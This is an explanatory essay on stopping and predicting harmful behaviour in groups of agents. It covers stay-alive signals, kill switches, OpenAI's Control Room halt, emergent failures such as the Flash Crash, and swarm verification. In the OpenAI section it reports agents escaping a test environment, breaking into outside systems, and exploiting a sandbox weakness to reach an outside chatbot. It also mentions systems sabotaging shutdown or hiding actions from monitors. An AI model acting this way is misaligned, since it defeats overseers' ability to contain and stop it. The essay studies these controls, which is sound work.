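Radio losses often come in bursts, so the independence assumption is unrealistic. Suppose the link still loses 1 percent of signals overall, but after each loss the next signal has a 50 percent chance of failing too. Under the three-miss rule, a healthy craft would last about 13 hours on average, instead of almost two years. Requiring a fourth miss would only double this, to about 27 hours. To choose a sensible limit, engineers would need to know how long interruptions last as well as how many signals the link loses.

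A failure of the ruler is worse, because every craft that depends on it misses the same signals. If one ruler serves all 1,000 craft and fails for ten minutes, the whole swarm dies within minutes, whether the limit is three, four or five misses. One such failure a year would average 2.7 craft a day, only about twice the 1.4 from random losses, but all 1,000 would die at once.

Dividing the swarm among ten rulers would limit the loss from each failure to 100 craft. If each ruler still failed once a year, the average loss would stay at 2.7 craft a day, but the mission would probably survive any single failure. Alternatively, each craft could accept a signal from any of several rulers. A healthy craft would then die only if all of those rulers went silent, but stopping a harmful craft would also require all of them to withhold the signal.

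Sterritt and Hinchey propose promoting a worker to replace a damaged ruler. With a limit of three missed signals, the swarm would have about three minutes to notice the failure, choose a replacement and have it start sending signals. If a solar storm blocked all the swarm's radios for longer than that, promoting a worker would not help.

Sleep is a better response to a short silence than self-destruction. In April 2014, the NASA magazine Tech Briefs described sleep, or quiescence, as a less extreme version of self-destruction, because a supervisor can wake the agent once the concerns are resolved. A designer could have craft sleep after three misses and destroy themselves only after, say, a week. The ten-minute failure would then only pause the swarm, provided the sleeping craft came to no harm.

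Deliberate interference is a further problem. Sterritt and Hinchey consider NASA's mission control a trusted private environment, which spares ANTS many of the security problems that agents face elsewhere. On an open network, an attacker could block the stay-alive signals and kill every agent that relied on them, or block kill commands to keep a harmful agent running.

### Mail for a retired server

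An agent can also become harmful because its surroundings changed while it was out of contact. Sterritt and Hinchey retell a case from Greenberg and colleagues' work on the security of mobile agents, which are programs that move between computers and run on the ones they visit. Operators retired a server called omega.univ.edu and moved its work to other machines. A few years later, somebody gave the old name to a new computer, and it began to receive mail, much of it three years old. Internet relays had been holding the mail until a machine with that name came back.

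Greenberg asked people to imagine a mobile agent in place of the mail. The agent would have genuine credentials and an intact program, and no procedure would have gone wrong, but it might still install a long-outdated upgrade to the network's operating system and bring down the whole network.

Self-repair would not help here because the agent has no fault to find. A lock would not help either, since no other agent is competing for the server. A version check might catch the problem, but only if the upgrade recorded which version it was meant to replace.

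The stay-alive signal fits this case well because it confirms both that an agent is behaving correctly and that it is still operating in the right context. But an agent stored on a relay is not running, so it cannot count missed signals. It would need to check for current permission on arrival, before doing anything else. Sterritt and Hinchey suggest that such an agent should sleep before a risky action and wait until somebody confirms it.

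They also propose an exchange called ALice, short for Autonomic License, in which a visiting agent and its host check each other's credentials. The old agent would pass a simple identity check, but the exchange is also meant to establish that the agent has a valid reason to be there. An agent that fails the exchange may have to destroy itself.

### Neighbours that send death signals

The ANTS proposal gives the decision to a ruler, but neighbouring agents can also make it. *Robust artificial life via artificial programmed death* (2008) describes HADES, a system for work that must never stop, such as security surveillance. A HADES agent that finds an irregularity in itself tries to repair it, and kills itself if the repair fails. When an agent detects that its neighbours keep malfunctioning, it sends messages urging them to kill themselves.

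This supplies something that Dijkstra's ring lacked, a way to get rid of a member that keeps misbehaving.

Olsen and Siegelmann (2007) present a simulation called HADES in *A Multi-Agent System that Attains Longevity via Death*. They are most concerned about aggressive agents that nobody can repair, which multiply and may use all of the system's resources and take it over. They describe their main contribution as a double protocol, with one signal for alerts and another for death.

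In Sterritt's terms, the death signal is weak apoptosis, because it works only if the faulty agent can still respond to it. HADES has some protection against agents that can no longer respond. *Artificial Death for Attaining System Longevity* explains that a "tumour" can form only after several mutations in a particular order, and that otherwise the agent either corrects itself or dies. This is reassuring about random damage, but less so about a healthy worker whose normal behaviour overloads a messenger.

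### What became of the proposal

Sterritt reports that the work with NASA led to 16 patents. The patents show that the ideas were new, but not that they work in practice. ANTS never flew, so no ruler ever withdrew a stay-alive signal from a worker in space.

His group later ran case studies of self-healing, the step before self-destruction, on robots with misaligned wheels, faulty sonar sensors, worn batteries and a defective stereo camera. The group also studied how to build programmed death into CubeSats, a type of small satellite, so that they would not add to the debris in orbit. This is closer to planned retirement than to stopping an agent that is harming its group.

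The most direct implementation Sterritt cites is in a master's dissertation by Jones, who programmed both self-destruction and stay-alive signals. Jones used them to compare how much memory two programming approaches needed, so the work provides little evidence on whether the signals protect a group of agents. Most other researchers who borrowed the idea of apoptosis used kill signals, which Sterritt considers the weaker form.

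Sterritt and Hinchey said that the lack of an agreed standard for agent systems had kept a general version from being developed further in practice. This work shows that programmers can build the signals and that death can control faulty agents in a simulated system. None of it tested stay-alive signals on real agents whose interaction was causing harm.

### What lawmakers require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that a human overseer can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. Either one must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. A power switch may not be enough, because a system that stops halfway through a task may not be in a safe state.

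Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced a US bill in July 2026 that would cover far fewer systems. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to do so if its system could cause catastrophic harm.

According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would generally apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earn the company at least $500 million a year. The government could act, for example, if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down or hid its actions from monitors, or if unintended behaviour killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. The government would have no switch of its own, so the company would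 have to carry out the order.

The response would escalate in steps, as in Sterritt and Hinchey's proposal. Officials could first have the company restrict access, reduce computing power or disable one capability. The developer might also have to move services that depended on the system to a backup or an earlier version. But a small company whose LLM agents were damaging its own servers would fall well below the bill's thresholds, so it would still have to design its own way of stopping them.

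### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI announced a large working example on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any model workload on the company's research infrastructure. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, sets out how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, the job obtains an identification number from Control Room.
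2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue.
4. If a monitoring system has ordered the job to stop, the engine refuses the request, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the system caches permissions to cope with the number of requests. An engine can therefore briefly act on a permission that Control Room has already withdrawn (a stale read). OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

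Control Room is a form of death by default because the engines need permission for each request and refuse all requests if Control Room fails. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule already covered research on frontier models when OpenAI announced it, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to the remaining research within days.

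A Control Room failure resembles a ruler's failure because it affects every job at once. But the engines can accept requests again when the service returns, so the jobs are closer to quiescent than dead. OpenAI can therefore block everything by default, whereas a swarm that destroyed itself after a few silent minutes could not recover.

OpenAI also put the stop in its inference programs, where a faulty job cannot easily disable it. Researchers write their own job code and change it often, but nearly all their requests pass through a small number of these programs. This solves the problem of the robot that learns to ignore its kill command, as long as the agent cannot obtain model output elsewhere. OpenAI continuously checks for jobs that bypass the system.

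Stopping the model does not necessarily stop everything it has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying research process may continue running without further model output. For example, a script that an agent had already launched could keep changing files. OpenAI has not published figures on how often it has used Control Room or how many false alarms have stopped a job, so outsiders cannot do the kind of calculation that exposed the flaw in the three-miss rule.

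OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm. OpenAI restructured its research systems after its agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on isolation alone.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that in September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an agent in training exploited a weakness in its isolated environment to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The automatic stop that OpenAI expected did not happen, and staff were unsure whether to end the run. They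 stopped it by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

Under a rule OpenAI had described in August, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that such an alert was false. The monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covered. In the September case, a faster switch would have saved very little time if staff had still taken two and a half hours to decide to use it.

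## Can harmful group behaviour be predicted from the individual agents?

The better engineers can predict a group's behaviour, the less often they need to stop an agent from outside. If they could work out that behaviour from the members' programs, as the FAST project hoped to do for ANTS, they could remove most harmful interactions before launch. Sterritt and Hinchey proposed self-destruction because they still expected unforeseen behaviour.

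Mogul (2006), in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, describes emergent misbehaviour as failures that nobody can easily predict by analysing anything simpler than the whole system. One of his examples is London's Millennium Footbridge, which swayed alarmingly when it opened in 2000. People on a slightly moving bridge adjust their steps to keep their balance, which pushes the bridge further and makes more people adjust. The bridge's engineers later tested it with growing crowds. It stayed fairly steady until about 160 people were walking on it, then began to sway strongly, so a test with 150 people would have missed the problem.

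### Synchronisation, oscillation, thrashing and livelock

Mogul wanted researchers to classify such failures so that engineers could recognise them. Unwanted synchronisation is a common kind. Internet routers, for example, send one another updates at regular intervals, and some restart their timers only after dealing with their own update and any that have just arrived. If two routers' updates overlap, both routers restart their timers at about the same moment and send together the next time. Together they stay busy for longer, which can overlap with a third router's update and synchronise that router too. Eventually many routers are busy at once, although nobody set their timers to match. Adding a random amount of time to each wait breaks up the synchronisation.

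Agents that react to old information can cause oscillation. Suppose 100 agents each send one job a minute to whichever of two servers had fewer jobs in the latest report. If the report shows 51 jobs on server A and 49 on server B, all 100 agents choose B. The next report shows 0 jobs on A and 100 on B, so they all choose A. From then on, the agents overload one server and leave the other idle, switching servers every minute.

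*Handling emergent resource use oscillations* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2005) attributes such swings to decisions that are reasonable for each agent but based on delayed information. It proposes giving out some misinformation as a remedy. In the example, telling half the agents the opposite of the truth would send 50 jobs to each server. Letting each agent see an up-to-date count before choosing would also work, but only if the agents chose one at a time.

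In thrashing, a computer spends most of its time moving data instead of using it. Suppose a machine has 16 gigabytes of memory and runs four programs that each need 4. A fifth program raises the total to 20. To make room, the operating system moves some of another program's data to disk, but that program soon needs the data back and displaces a third program's data. All five programs slow down, including the four that ran well before. The machine has to run fewer programs at once. Locks would not help, because the programs are not reading or changing one another's data.

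A livelock can arise when a task has to clear a queue that other tasks keep filling. Morton (2002), in *Re: What is a livelock?*, describes one in the Linux operating system. A routine that wrote waiting data to disk would not finish while other tasks kept producing more data. A change to another component, meant to make disk access fairer, had exposed this fault in how the two worked together.

### Emergent behaviour or an ordinary bug

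Some readers thought Mogul had given a new name to bad design. In *11/3 Reviews*, a set of student reviews from Brown University, Gomez (2009) argues that ants and drivers act without seeing the whole system, but software usually has an architect who does see it, and if the architect fails to predict the system's behaviour, the system is simply buggy. Another student, James Tavares, adds that the definition will shift as programmers learn to avoid old mistakes.

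Mogul had expected this objection. Being able to explain a failure afterwards does not mean anyone could have predicted it. Rushby takes a middle position in *Emergent Misbehavior*. He thinks such failures are probably just unexpected, but that treating them as a different kind of failure may still be useful when a system is complicated enough.

LibreTexts' *War Stories* describes a case that fits both views. In a tree-shaped network, a message meant for everyone travels up to the root, which sends it back down the tree. Suppose somebody unplugs a cable and somebody else then sends such a message. When the message reaches the loose end, it bounces back and arrives at the other end looking like a new message on its way up. The root sends it down again, and the cycle repeats as fast as the network can carry the message.

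Anyone who knew how the cable reflected signals and how the root handled messages could have worked this out, so in that sense it was an ordinary bug. But someone had to think to consider two seemingly unrelated layers of the network together, with a cable unplugged, and calling it a bug doesn't make that any easier. Gomez's argument is also much weaker when the agents belong to different companies, because then no architect can see the whole system.

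### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, many firms in the US financial markets were trading through automated programs, and none of them could inspect the others' code. That afternoon the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell to 998.5 points below its opening level, or about 9 percent, and then quickly recovered much of the loss.

Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate these markets, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The crash began with the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies.

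| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | An investment firm's program starts to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini's price falls by about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
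| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and soon begins to rise |
| 2:51 | The investment firm's program stops selling |

The firm had set its program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule is sensible if high volume means that many people want to buy. At first, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, bought much of what the program sold. But they did not want to keep the contracts, and soon began rapidly reselling them to one another. Each resale added to the volume without bringing in a new long-term buyer. As CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains, the selling program responded to the higher volume by selling more.

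Trading volume had become misleading by the last burst before the pause. Under the 9 percent rule, 27,000 contracts of volume would call for selling another 2,430, but the high-frequency traders had added only about 200 contracts to their holdings.

The trouble spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs paused when they detected the unusual movements, which left few buyers or sellers. Some well-known companies' shares briefly traded at a cent, and others at $100,000.

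The five-second pause gave buyers time to return and ended the fall in the E-Mini, without anyone having to decide which program was at fault. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the investment firm's program kept selling for more than five minutes afterwards, into a rising market. The same program did much less harm once the other traders behaved differently.

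### Disputes over the cause

FOW's figures give some support to the staff's emphasis on the large sale. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the program sold about 35,000 contracts. Sellers who were not just trading back and forth sold about 80,000 in all, and buyers of the same kind bought about 50,000. The program sold more than the difference of 30,000. This doesn't prove the market would have stayed calm without the program, since other traders might have acted differently too.

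The commissions expressed no view on their staff's findings. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded that there was no single culprit. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, points out that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day and buyers were already scarce. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* offers what it calls suggestive evidence that the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets in line had broken down. The large seller then had to rely on the buyers in one market.

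In 2015, US authorities accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of placing large sell orders that he never meant to complete. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* quotes the CFTC's allegation that this "directly contributed" to the crash. If so, the crash resulted partly from deliberate deception and not purely from accidental interaction. Some researchers think it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash, because the state of the market and the large sale are enough to explain it.

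The role of high-frequency traders is also disputed. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) found that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by taking available trades ahead of slower participants. In another version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues compared the day of the crash with the three previous days and reported that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell.

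A firm that watched only its own program might have seen the same pattern on a quiet day and during the crash. Testing the selling program against recorded market data would not have revealed the danger either, because recorded volume does not rise when the program sells. The engineers would have needed a simulation in which other traders reacted to the sales. Even a simple one might have exposed the feedback, if the engineers had thought to let the traders resell to one another.

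### Why no method can check every group size

Given enough time and memory, a model checker can determine whether any fixed number of agents with finitely many states has a given property, without somebody having to think of the right test. But a swarm gains and loses members, so engineers would like an answer that covers every size. Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that this problem is undecidable in general, so no procedure can give the right answer in every case.

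One way to see why is to use agents as the memory of a computer:

1. Take any computer program. Give each agent one cell of memory and simple rules for passing control to its neighbours, so that a group of *n* agents can run the program for as long as it needs no more than *n* cells. If it needs more, the group stops.
2. Define the harmful event as the program reaching its end.
3. If the program would eventually end, it uses only a finite number of cells, so every group with at least that many agents will cause the harmful event. If the program would run forever, no group of any size will cause it.
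4. A procedure that could always tell whether every group size is safe could therefore tell whether any program will ever end. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

So no general formula can use the agents' rules to calculate a group size at which it is safe to stop checking. If one existed, an engineer could answer the question by checking every group up to that size. A group could behave correctly at every size that anyone has time to check and fail at a larger one. The problem is undecidable even when identical agents in a ring only pass around a token with two possible values.

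The theorem rules out a single method that works for all possible agents, but a method might still work for a particular swarm. It also applies only when there is no limit on the group's size. ANTS was to have 1,000 craft, so a finite check would have been enough in principle, provided that each craft had finitely many states. The practical obstacle was the enormous number of combinations. The theorem is also not a reason to prefer simulation, which covers only the runs that somebody tries.

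### When three robots settle every larger swarm

For some kinds of swarm, checking a few small groups is enough to predict how larger ones will behave. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) tests the alpha algorithm, a published set of rules meant to keep robots together. A robot moves forward while enough other robots are within radio range. If it loses contact, it turns round and drives back. When it regains contact, it makes a random quarter turn and carries on.

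The robots moved on a grid of 5 by 5 squares in which a robot that leaves one edge reappears at the opposite one. Kouvaros and Lomuscio wanted to know whether every robot would keep regaining contact, however long the swarm ran. (Strictly, each robot also had to know that it would.)

Their method tracks a few robots in full. For the rest, it records only which states are occupied by at least one robot, not how many robots are in each. This simplified model allows everything a real group can do, so a property that holds in the model holds for every group size. If the property fails in the model, the simplification may be the cause. The method then looks for a cutoff, a group size at which real robots can reproduce all the relevant behaviour of the model, so that adding more robots cannot change whether the property holds.

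For the alpha algorithm, the cutoff was three. The property held for two robots but failed for three, so it fails for every larger swarm. In the failing case, two robots set off east and one sets off west. The two stay in contact and keep going. The third loses contact, turns round and follows them east, but never catches up because all the robots move at the same speed.

| Robots | States | Time to check | Does the property hold? |
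|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 423 | 1 second | No |
| 3 (the cutoff) | 177,243 | 15 seconds | No |
| 5 | 2.76 × 10^34 | 197 seconds | No |
| 7 | Unknown | Ran out of time | Unknown |

The search for the cutoff took about nine minutes. Together with the small checks, it answered the question for swarms of any size, whereas checking larger swarms one by one was already impossible at seven robots. The method also found a real fault, which is better evidence for it than a proof that there were no faults would have been.

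This method may search forever, because some swarms have no cutoff. Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that it covers only a small fraction of possible swarms. They add that it cannot analyse ways of avoiding collisions, because it assumes a finite environment.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* applies a second method, which always finishes, to another set of rules, the beta algorithm. The method calculates a threshold size, and a property either holds for all swarms of at least that size or fails for all of them. Checking one swarm at the threshold therefore settles all the larger ones, and engineers can check the smaller ones individually. The property tested was that all the robots would eventually join one permanent cluster and know that they had. On a 5 by 5 grid the threshold was 16 robots, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio conclude that the property fails for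 swarms of 16 or more.

The second method had not yet been built into software. Using it would mean checking 16 robots, which could be very hard, given that seven were already too many for the alpha algorithm.

The second method does not contradict Apt and Kozen, because it restricts what the robots can do. A robot can react to which actions its neighbours take, but not directly to how many neighbours take the same action. Under that restriction, adding robots eventually stops producing new kinds of behaviour.

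The restriction also means the model can't represent the overloaded messenger. If workers all transmit at once by the same action, a messenger modelled this way gets the same input from thirteen of them as from one. The first method can represent the overload because its model of the surroundings can count up to a fixed limit. With that method, any cutoff would have to be at least thirteen, so checking three or four workers could not settle the question.

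Researchers have extended this work to swarms whose agents have faults or act probabilistically. In *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio insert faults into the agents' rules and ask whether a group of unknown size can tolerate them. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano show that the general problem is also undecidable for robots that act probabilistically, as the ANTS leaders did in the FAST models, and offer a method that works in some cases.

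All these methods need fixed, known rules, so they do not apply to craft that learn or to language models. Cutoffs might still help engineers check the protocols around LLM agents.

### Experiments on groups of LLM agents

Evidence about the language models themselves has to come from running them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the possible failures by the agents' goals. Agents that share a goal may miscoordinate, and agents with different goals may conflict. Agents may also collude when people want them to compete.

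In one experiment on miscoordination, they trained language models on the driving conventions of different countries, which differ on which side drivers should pull over to when an emergency vehicle approaches. Each convention works when everyone follows it. Models trained on different conventions blocked the vehicle far more often than models without this training. Testing either model only with others trained on the same convention would have missed the problem, but anyone who compared the two conventions could have predicted it.

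*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how errors grow under different team structures. It compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, structure and task, with the same tools and computing budgets. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams, whose members did not communicate, and by a factor of 4.4 in centralised teams, where a coordinator could check the work.

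These factors are better read as an index of how far mistakes spread. They can't be ratios of failed tasks, because a team could fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent only if the single agent failed less than 6 percent of the time, and the single agents in this study failed much more often. Whether teams outscored a single agent depended on the task. Centralised teams did 80.9 percent better on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent.

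Kim and colleagues also built a formula to predict a team's performance. It explained about half the variation in scores and correctly identified the best structure for 87 percent of the combinations held back for testing. This is good evidence that group behaviour is at least partly predictable. But the formula relies partly on measurements of how teams coordinate, such as how much work they duplicate. Those measurements come from running teams, so the formula doesn't predict a team's behaviour from tests on its members alone.

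### Absent or merely untested

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, come closest to showing a behaviour that exists only in a group. They repeatedly paired agents at random from populations of 24 to 200. Each agent in a pair chose a name from a list, and both gained points if the names matched. The agents remembered their own recent rounds. Whole populations settled on one name, even though the agents did not know they belonged to a larger population.

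In some cases, populations also settled on one of two names much more often than the other, even though an agent with no memory of earlier rounds was equally likely to choose either. The agents' first choices therefore did not predict which name the populations would favour.

The bias may still have been present in the individual agents. Suppose new agents choose name A or B with equal probability, but after a mismatch each chooses A 60 percent of the time. Two new agents match on A in 25 percent of cases, match on B in 25 percent, and disagree in the other 50 percent, in which case they try again until they match. On each further try, they both choose A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both choose B with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Pairs that disagree at first therefore settle on A in 0.36/0.52, or about 69 percent, of cases. Overall, about 60 percent of pairs settle on A. In a larger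 population, agents that copy the more common name could make it nearly certain that the group settles on A.

A researcher could look for such a tendency in a single agent by giving it an invented history of mismatches and recording its next choice. If it preferred A, the bias was already in the individual, and the earlier test would have missed it because it used the wrong question. Similarly, a test of one agent in the dining philosophers problem could show that it nearly always reaches for the same fork first. That is most of what an engineer needs to know to predict the deadlock, even though nobody can observe a deadlock in one agent.

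The overloaded messenger is different because a test of one worker, however thorough, leaves out the other twelve. Multiplying one worker's load on the messenger by the number of workers would still predict the overload. In most of these cases, prediction fails because somebody left out part of the arrangement, such as the number of agents or the age of their information.

Group tests can supply some of the missing information, but their results may not hold for groups of other sizes. In the dining philosophers test, doubling the group made deadlock much rarer, while the alpha algorithm worked for two robots and failed for three. It can also be hard to tell whether the group caused a behaviour. Cursor's agents began to avoid difficult work when they shared a task file under optimistic control. Finding out whether the other agents contributed to this would require giving a single agent the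 same project under the same rules.

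## Can agents tell that they are causing the failure?

Engineers can only partly predict how a group of agents will behave, so some harmful interactions will first appear while the agents are running. The agents can correct these only if they notice them, and each agent usually sees only a small part of the system.

A worker that sends data through the overloaded messenger, for instance, gets the same readings whether or not the messenger is keeping up. A cleverer worker would do no better, because any rule gives the same answer when it gets the same information. (For the same reason, a machine in Dijkstra's ring cannot detect that the ring has recovered.)

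A report on the messenger's backlog would let the worker detect that the group was failing, but not whether the worker itself was the cause.

### A robot that holds back its swarm

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, studied a robot that harms its group because it has only partly failed. Ten small wheeled robots had to move together towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could sense whether the beacon's light reached it, but not the beacon's direction, and the robots in front shaded those behind. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than shaded robots did, and this difference carried the whole swarm towards the beacon. The effect needs at least five robots.

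Every robot flashed an infrared signal to keep the swarm together. If a robot went 2.5 seconds without having to avoid anything, it estimated the centre of the swarm from the flashes around it and turned that way.

A robot that lost all power stopped flashing, and the others steered around it as an obstacle. A robot that lost only its motors kept flashing, so its neighbours still counted it as part of the swarm and kept turning back towards it. Bjerknes and Winfield describe such a robot as anchoring the swarm. They ran each case ten times and measured how long the rest of the swarm took to get away.

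| What failed | Average time to break free |
|---|---|
| Nothing that slows the swarm (for comparison) | 328 s |
| One robot, completely | 387 s |
| Two robots, completely | 453 s |
| One robot, motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 s, and the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

Even in those six runs, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the two broken ones.

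The healthy robots were following their rules correctly. The faulty robot's problem should be easier to detect than the ANTS worker's, because something in the robot has broken and it could compare its motor commands with its actual movement. But the swarm's rules included no such check. If the robot had detected the fault and switched itself off, the swarm would have needed about 387 seconds to get away instead of 879. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) also says that shutting down or abandoning faulty robots solves the anchoring problem, but that doing so may leave too few robots for a long task.

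### Why adding robots stops helping

It might seem that a swarm could outlast its failures simply by having spare robots. Bjerknes and Winfield first model it as a group of *N* robots in which at least *k* must work. If robots last *M* hours on average, the chance that one still works after *t* hours is *p* = e^(−*t*/*M*). The chance that enough of them still work is

*P* = Σ C(*N*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *N*

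where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* robots out of *N*. They took *M* = 8 hours from an earlier study of 13 robots. For ten robots of which five must work, the formula gives 99.5 percent after 100 minutes, 84 percent after four hours and 29 percent after eight. If five working robots were always enough, every extra robot would raise these figures.

But a failed robot also delays the others, and the delay grows with the swarm. A bigger swarm moves more slowly, at a speed proportional to 1/√*N*, and it is wider, with a diameter proportional to √*N*. To leave a failed robot behind, it has to move half its own diameter on average, which takes a time proportional to

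√*N* / (1/√*N*) = *N*

One motor failure held back ten robots for 879 seconds, so the model uses 87.9 seconds per robot. Two motor failures in a swarm of ten stopped it permanently in four out of ten runs. Bjerknes and Winfield therefore assume that a swarm can free itself only if no more than 10 percent of its robots fail.

Doubling the swarm doubles the time it needs to break free, and it also doubles the number of robots that could fail in that time. The expected number of failures roughly quadruples, while the number the swarm can tolerate only doubles. Their formula and constants give these results:

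| Robots | Time to break free | Failures tolerated | Failures expected in that time | Chance that the swarm keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 1 | 0.3 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 min | 2 | 1.2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 min | 4 | 4.6 | 51% |
| 100 | 146 min | 10 | 26 | Under 0.1% |

Using longer-lasting robots helps more than adding robots. A swarm of 70 robots that last 24 hours on average is about as reliable as a swarm of 20 that last 8 hours.

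The exact figures are tentative because they are extrapolated from tests with ten robots and assume that every failure is of the worst kind. The link between size and speed is also specific to this set of rules. But this swarm still disproves the common assumption that swarms are robust simply because they have many members, since it has to leave failed robots behind faster than new ones fail. Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that large swarms need an active way to detect and deal with faulty members, which they compare to an immune response.

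### Three agents and one liar

Robots could watch one another and vote on which of them has failed, but a faulty robot also votes, and it may report different things to different neighbours. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how many non-faulty members a group needs to reach agreement despite such faults. Its argument about generals and traitors applies equally to spacecraft.

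Suppose a lead agent orders two worker agents, A and B, to move or to stay. Workers that are not faulty must do the same thing as each other, and they must follow the order if the lead agent is not faulty. The workers can compare messages, but one of the three agents may be faulty and nobody knows which.

1. Suppose the ruler is sound and orders both workers to move. B is faulty and tells A that the order was to stay. A must move, because a sound ruler ordered it to.
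2. Now suppose the ruler is faulty. It orders A to move and B to stay, and B truthfully reports its order to A.
3. A has received the same messages in both cases: "move" from the ruler and "stay" from B. It can't tell the cases apart, so it must move in both.
4. The same reasoning applies to B. If the ruler orders it to stay and A reports "move", B must stay, because A could be the liar.
5. When the ruler is faulty, therefore, A moves and B stays, although both workers are sound.

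No rule can prevent this with three agents. In general, a group needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to cope with *m* faulty ones, so more than two-thirds must work correctly.

Adding a third worker, C, solves the problem when only one craft is faulty. Each worker passes the ruler's order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders it heard. If C is faulty, A and B each still hear the ruler's true order twice. If the ruler is faulty and orders A and B to move but C to stay, every worker hears "move" twice and "stay" once, so they all move.

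The workers agree without learning which craft is at fault, because A hears "stay" from C whether C invented the order or the ruler sent it. This kind of vote limits the damage a faulty agent can do but doesn't show which agent needs repair. It also needs many messages: 9 to cope with one faulty craft among four, 156 for two among seven, and 3,609 for three among ten.

Signed messages remove the two-thirds limit. If nobody could forge the ruler's signature, A would have two contradictory orders signed by the ruler and would know that the ruler was faulty. But a signature proves only who sent a message, so it would not help with the overloaded messenger, whose workers all report honestly. A vote also can't correct an error that most voters share, which is a particular danger when the voters are copies of one language model.

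### A model's own mistakes

LLM agents can reread and reconsider their work, but *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that models of the time could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Trying to do so could make their answers worse.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models miss their own errors because they don't know better. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and then let the model continue. The blind spot is the share of its correcting ability that a model loses when the error appears to be its own:

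blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

Across 14 open non-reasoning models, the blind spot averaged 64.5 percent. At that average, a model that recovered from 80 of 100 user errors would recover from only about 28 of its own. The blind spot was 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

These errors were planted. When Tsui presented models' real mistakes to them as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

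Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, which shrank its blind spot by 76 percent. Adding "Wait" after the error, with no training, cut the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average across the models. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. After errors in its own replies, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 57 percent of the time, or 90 percent with "Wait" added. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached it 91 percent of the time.

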